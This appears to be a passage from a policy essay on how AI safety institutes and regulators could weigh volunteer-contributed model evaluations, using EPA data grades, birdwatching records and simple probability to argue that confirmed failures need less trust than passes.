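Governments also use such comparisons in political arguments. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports on 19 public and private tests of earlier models. In the same announcement, the US Secretary of Commerce said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". No company was fined, but a volunteer who ports a science test may not expect a minister to use the results this way.

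### Matching the checks to the decision

The safety institutes already vary their practice by purpose, but they have not published anything like EPA's grades. The table shows one way to apply EPA's approach to contributed evaluations.

| Use | What a mistake could cause | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a model is set up correctly | A few lost hours | The code runs, and a familiar model gets roughly its usual score |
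| Measuring the effect of better prompts or tools | A misleading research result | Same version, items and scorer before and after; staff read some of the logs |
| Making sense of a surprising score | Staff dismiss a real danger or chase a bug | A second test that other people built; logs from both |
| Looking for failures | Time spent on false alarms | Staff repeat each reported failure, and someone competent reads the reply |
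| Publishing a comparison of models | Buyers and ministers prefer the worse model | Tests chosen in advance; a checked sample of labels; a scorer checked on each model's replies; some held-out items; margins of error |
| Advising that a risk is low | People rely on a dangerous model | Outside review of what the test measures; held-out tests; proof that the test can detect an unsafe model |
| Formal action against a company | A wrongful penalty, or a lost case that leaves a dangerous model on sale | Officials repeat the finding themselves on the version that is on sale, by a second method where possible, with complete records, and hear the company's reply |

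The rows are not strictly ranked, because a test with garbled items can be useless for a comparison and still help staff find a real failure.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

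Lawyers for a company facing such a fine could ask who wrote the items, whether a competitor paid for them, which version of the model officials tested, and whether anyone has changed the scorer since. The maintainers of a public evaluation library may not know who paid. The sample-handling records that EPA omits for school projects exist partly for disputes like this. The equivalent for AI is an unbroken record of each run.

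A regulator can still use a contributed test to decide what to investigate, as EPA expects agencies to use volunteers' ozone readings for screening. Officials then base the case on their own findings.

### Why a failure needs less trust than a pass

The table sets much lower requirements for an institute to look for failures than to advise that a risk is low. The argument for this difference has five premises.

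1. A reported failure is a claim about at least one case: asked this question, this model gave this dangerous reply.
2. Someone else can put the same question to the same model and read what comes back.
3. If the reply is dangerous, faults in the rest of the test don't make it any safer.
4. To call a model safe because it passed is to make a claim about a whole class of cases, including all those that nobody tried.
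5. Running the test again can't establish that claim, because the same cases remain untried and the scorer overlooks the same mistakes.

An institute can therefore act on a failure from a test it doesn't much trust, as long as staff confirm the failure, but it needs good reason to trust a test before it relies on a pass.

Others can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability if it succeeds in a test, such as breaking into a simulated network, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been given poor tools. US AISI and UK AISI warn that their results for o1 may understate what it could do, partly because they spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They also say that nobody should take the results as a sign that the model is safe or fit for release. CAISI similarly calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse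 the model, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

The third premise is the most open to dispute, because somebody has to judge that the reply is dangerous. Any toxicologist can confirm that advice to induce vomiting after drinking drain cleaner can harm a parent who follows it. Other cases are harder to judge. CAISI's private biology test measures whether a model complies with a sensitive request and how much detail it gives, but not whether the details are accurate. If a model confidently gives a recipe that doesn't work, its safeguards have failed, but the recipe may not help an attacker. An institute can report the safeguard failure from the reply alone, but it needs an expert to judge whether the recipe would help an attacker.

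The fourth premise can be put in numbers. Suppose a model gives safe advice on all 200 poisoning items, with no errors in the items or the scorer. If they were a random sample of parents' questions, the institute could be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than

$$1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

of such questions. Among a million questions, that still allows for nearly 15,000 dangerous replies. And items that nurses write at a desk are not a random sample of what parents ask, so the true limit could be higher.

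Birdwatching records are also better evidence of presence than of absence. One clear photograph of a hairy woodpecker in a wood is enough to show that the species was there, whoever took the picture. A list without the woodpecker may mean that the bird was absent, that the observer overlooked it, or that she recorded only the birds that interested her.

eBird deals with this last possibility by asking whether a list is complete, which turns a missing species into evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that woodpeckers live in the wood, and an observer notices them on 30% of one-hour walks if they do. After $k$ complete lists without one, the probability that they are there is

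$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7^k}{0.5 \times 0.7^k + 0.5}.$$

That comes to 41% after one walk and 14% after five. The analyst can't do this calculation with an incomplete list, because she doesn't know whether the observer would have listed a woodpecker after noticing one. The formula also assumes that each walk gives a new chance to notice the bird. For an owl that only calls at night, a hundred daytime walks would be hardly better than one, just as a hundred runs of the poisoning test won't show how a model replies to questions that aren't in the test.

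An AI evaluation is equivalent to a complete list when the contributor reports every item, including those the model passed and those that crashed, along with the settings and the number of attempts. The replies that Singapore's participants flagged for bias were more like casual sightings, because the figures left out the replies they didn't flag. A developer that publishes only the tests its model did well on also submits an incomplete list.

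Even with a complete record, an institute doesn't know how likely the test was to catch a dangerous model. It can estimate this by running the test on a model known to be unsafe, such as an open-weight model that staff have trained to give bad advice about a few household chemicals. Suppose there is again an even chance that the new model has a serious fault of this kind. If the test catches 30% of such models, a pass lowers that chance to 41%. If it catches 95%, a pass lowers it to about 5%. This assumes that a model without the fault always passes, and that the new model would fail in much the same way as the one the staff trained. An institute that wants to give a pass any weight should at least try this. Otherwise, developers could fairly complain that no result will ever count in their favour.

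### False alarms and failures that don't recur

The usual objection to acting on weak tests is that false alarms waste resources. False alarms are also likely to be common. Suppose an institute runs 100 contributed evaluations on a new model, and five of them test for dangerous behavior the model really has. If the tests raise an alarm in four of those five cases and in 10% of the other 95, staff get 13 or 14 alarms, about 70% of them false.

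If staff need half a day to check each alarm, they will spend about a week on all of them, which seems reasonable for finding four real dangers. False alarms do serious harm when an institute announces a danger, or a government delays a release, before anyone has read the replies. The institutes can also ask the developer about an alarm. They shared their first findings on o1 with OpenAI before the release, which lets a company point out errors such as a test run with the wrong settings.

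But half a day is not always enough to check an alarm. If an agent passed a hacking task, finding out whether it did the work or only found the answer can mean reading a very long transcript. Checking a dangerous reply in Yoruba takes someone who speaks the language, and a suspicious biology protocol may need a specialist whom several institutes want at once. Testing whether the protocol works may not even be safe. When checks are this slow, an institute has to rank alarms by how much harm could result if they were real, and some will wait. It shouldn't treat those as confirmed, or drop them because the contributor is unknown.

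A contributor can also raise an alarm publicly before the institute has looked at it. The institute can't prevent that, but it can decline to repeat the claim until its staff have reproduced it, and say publicly if they try and fail.

There is a better objection to the second premise. Models' replies vary from run to run, so a real failure may not appear again when someone else asks the question. If a model fails on a fraction $q$ of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ tries is

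$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

Staff need 299 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 attempts, and about 30,000 tries for one that occurs once in 10,000. The rarer failure may still matter, because a chatbot that fails at that rate would give about 1,000 dangerous replies if it answered ten million questions about poisons.

In its test on the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that one success that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given initial access. This conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports because, as the institutes acknowledge, the simulation had no active defenders. But they were right not to let nine failures outweigh one success. If the true success rate is one in ten, another laboratory that made only three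 attempts would see no success 73% of the time, so it would be wrong to report three failures as refuting the finding.

Failing to reproduce a result is weak evidence against it unless the laboratory made enough attempts. The number of attempts should depend on how often the contributor saw the model fail, which is another reason to ask for a complete record. A dangerous reply seen once in 20 tries takes far fewer attempts to reproduce than one seen once in 20,000. Staff can also vary the prompt's wording slightly, since a failure that appears once in 1,000 tries with one phrasing may appear often with another.

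Some failures can't be repeated because the developer has updated or withdrawn the model. Differences in how people implement the same test can also prevent others from reproducing a result, which UK AISI gives as one reason for building a standard tool for hacking tests. In these cases the original log is the only evidence. It is stronger evidence if an institute ran the test itself or if the developer's own records contain the same exchange, because a contributor could easily invent a log.

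An institute can record an unrepeated failure as unconfirmed and use it to decide what to test next. If a second contributor later reports something similar from a separately written test, staff have a good reason to make many more attempts to reproduce the failure. The Commission would need more than that to impose a fine or a ban. A company can fairly argue that it can't defend itself against a single reply that nobody has been able to reproduce, from a version of the model that no longer exists.
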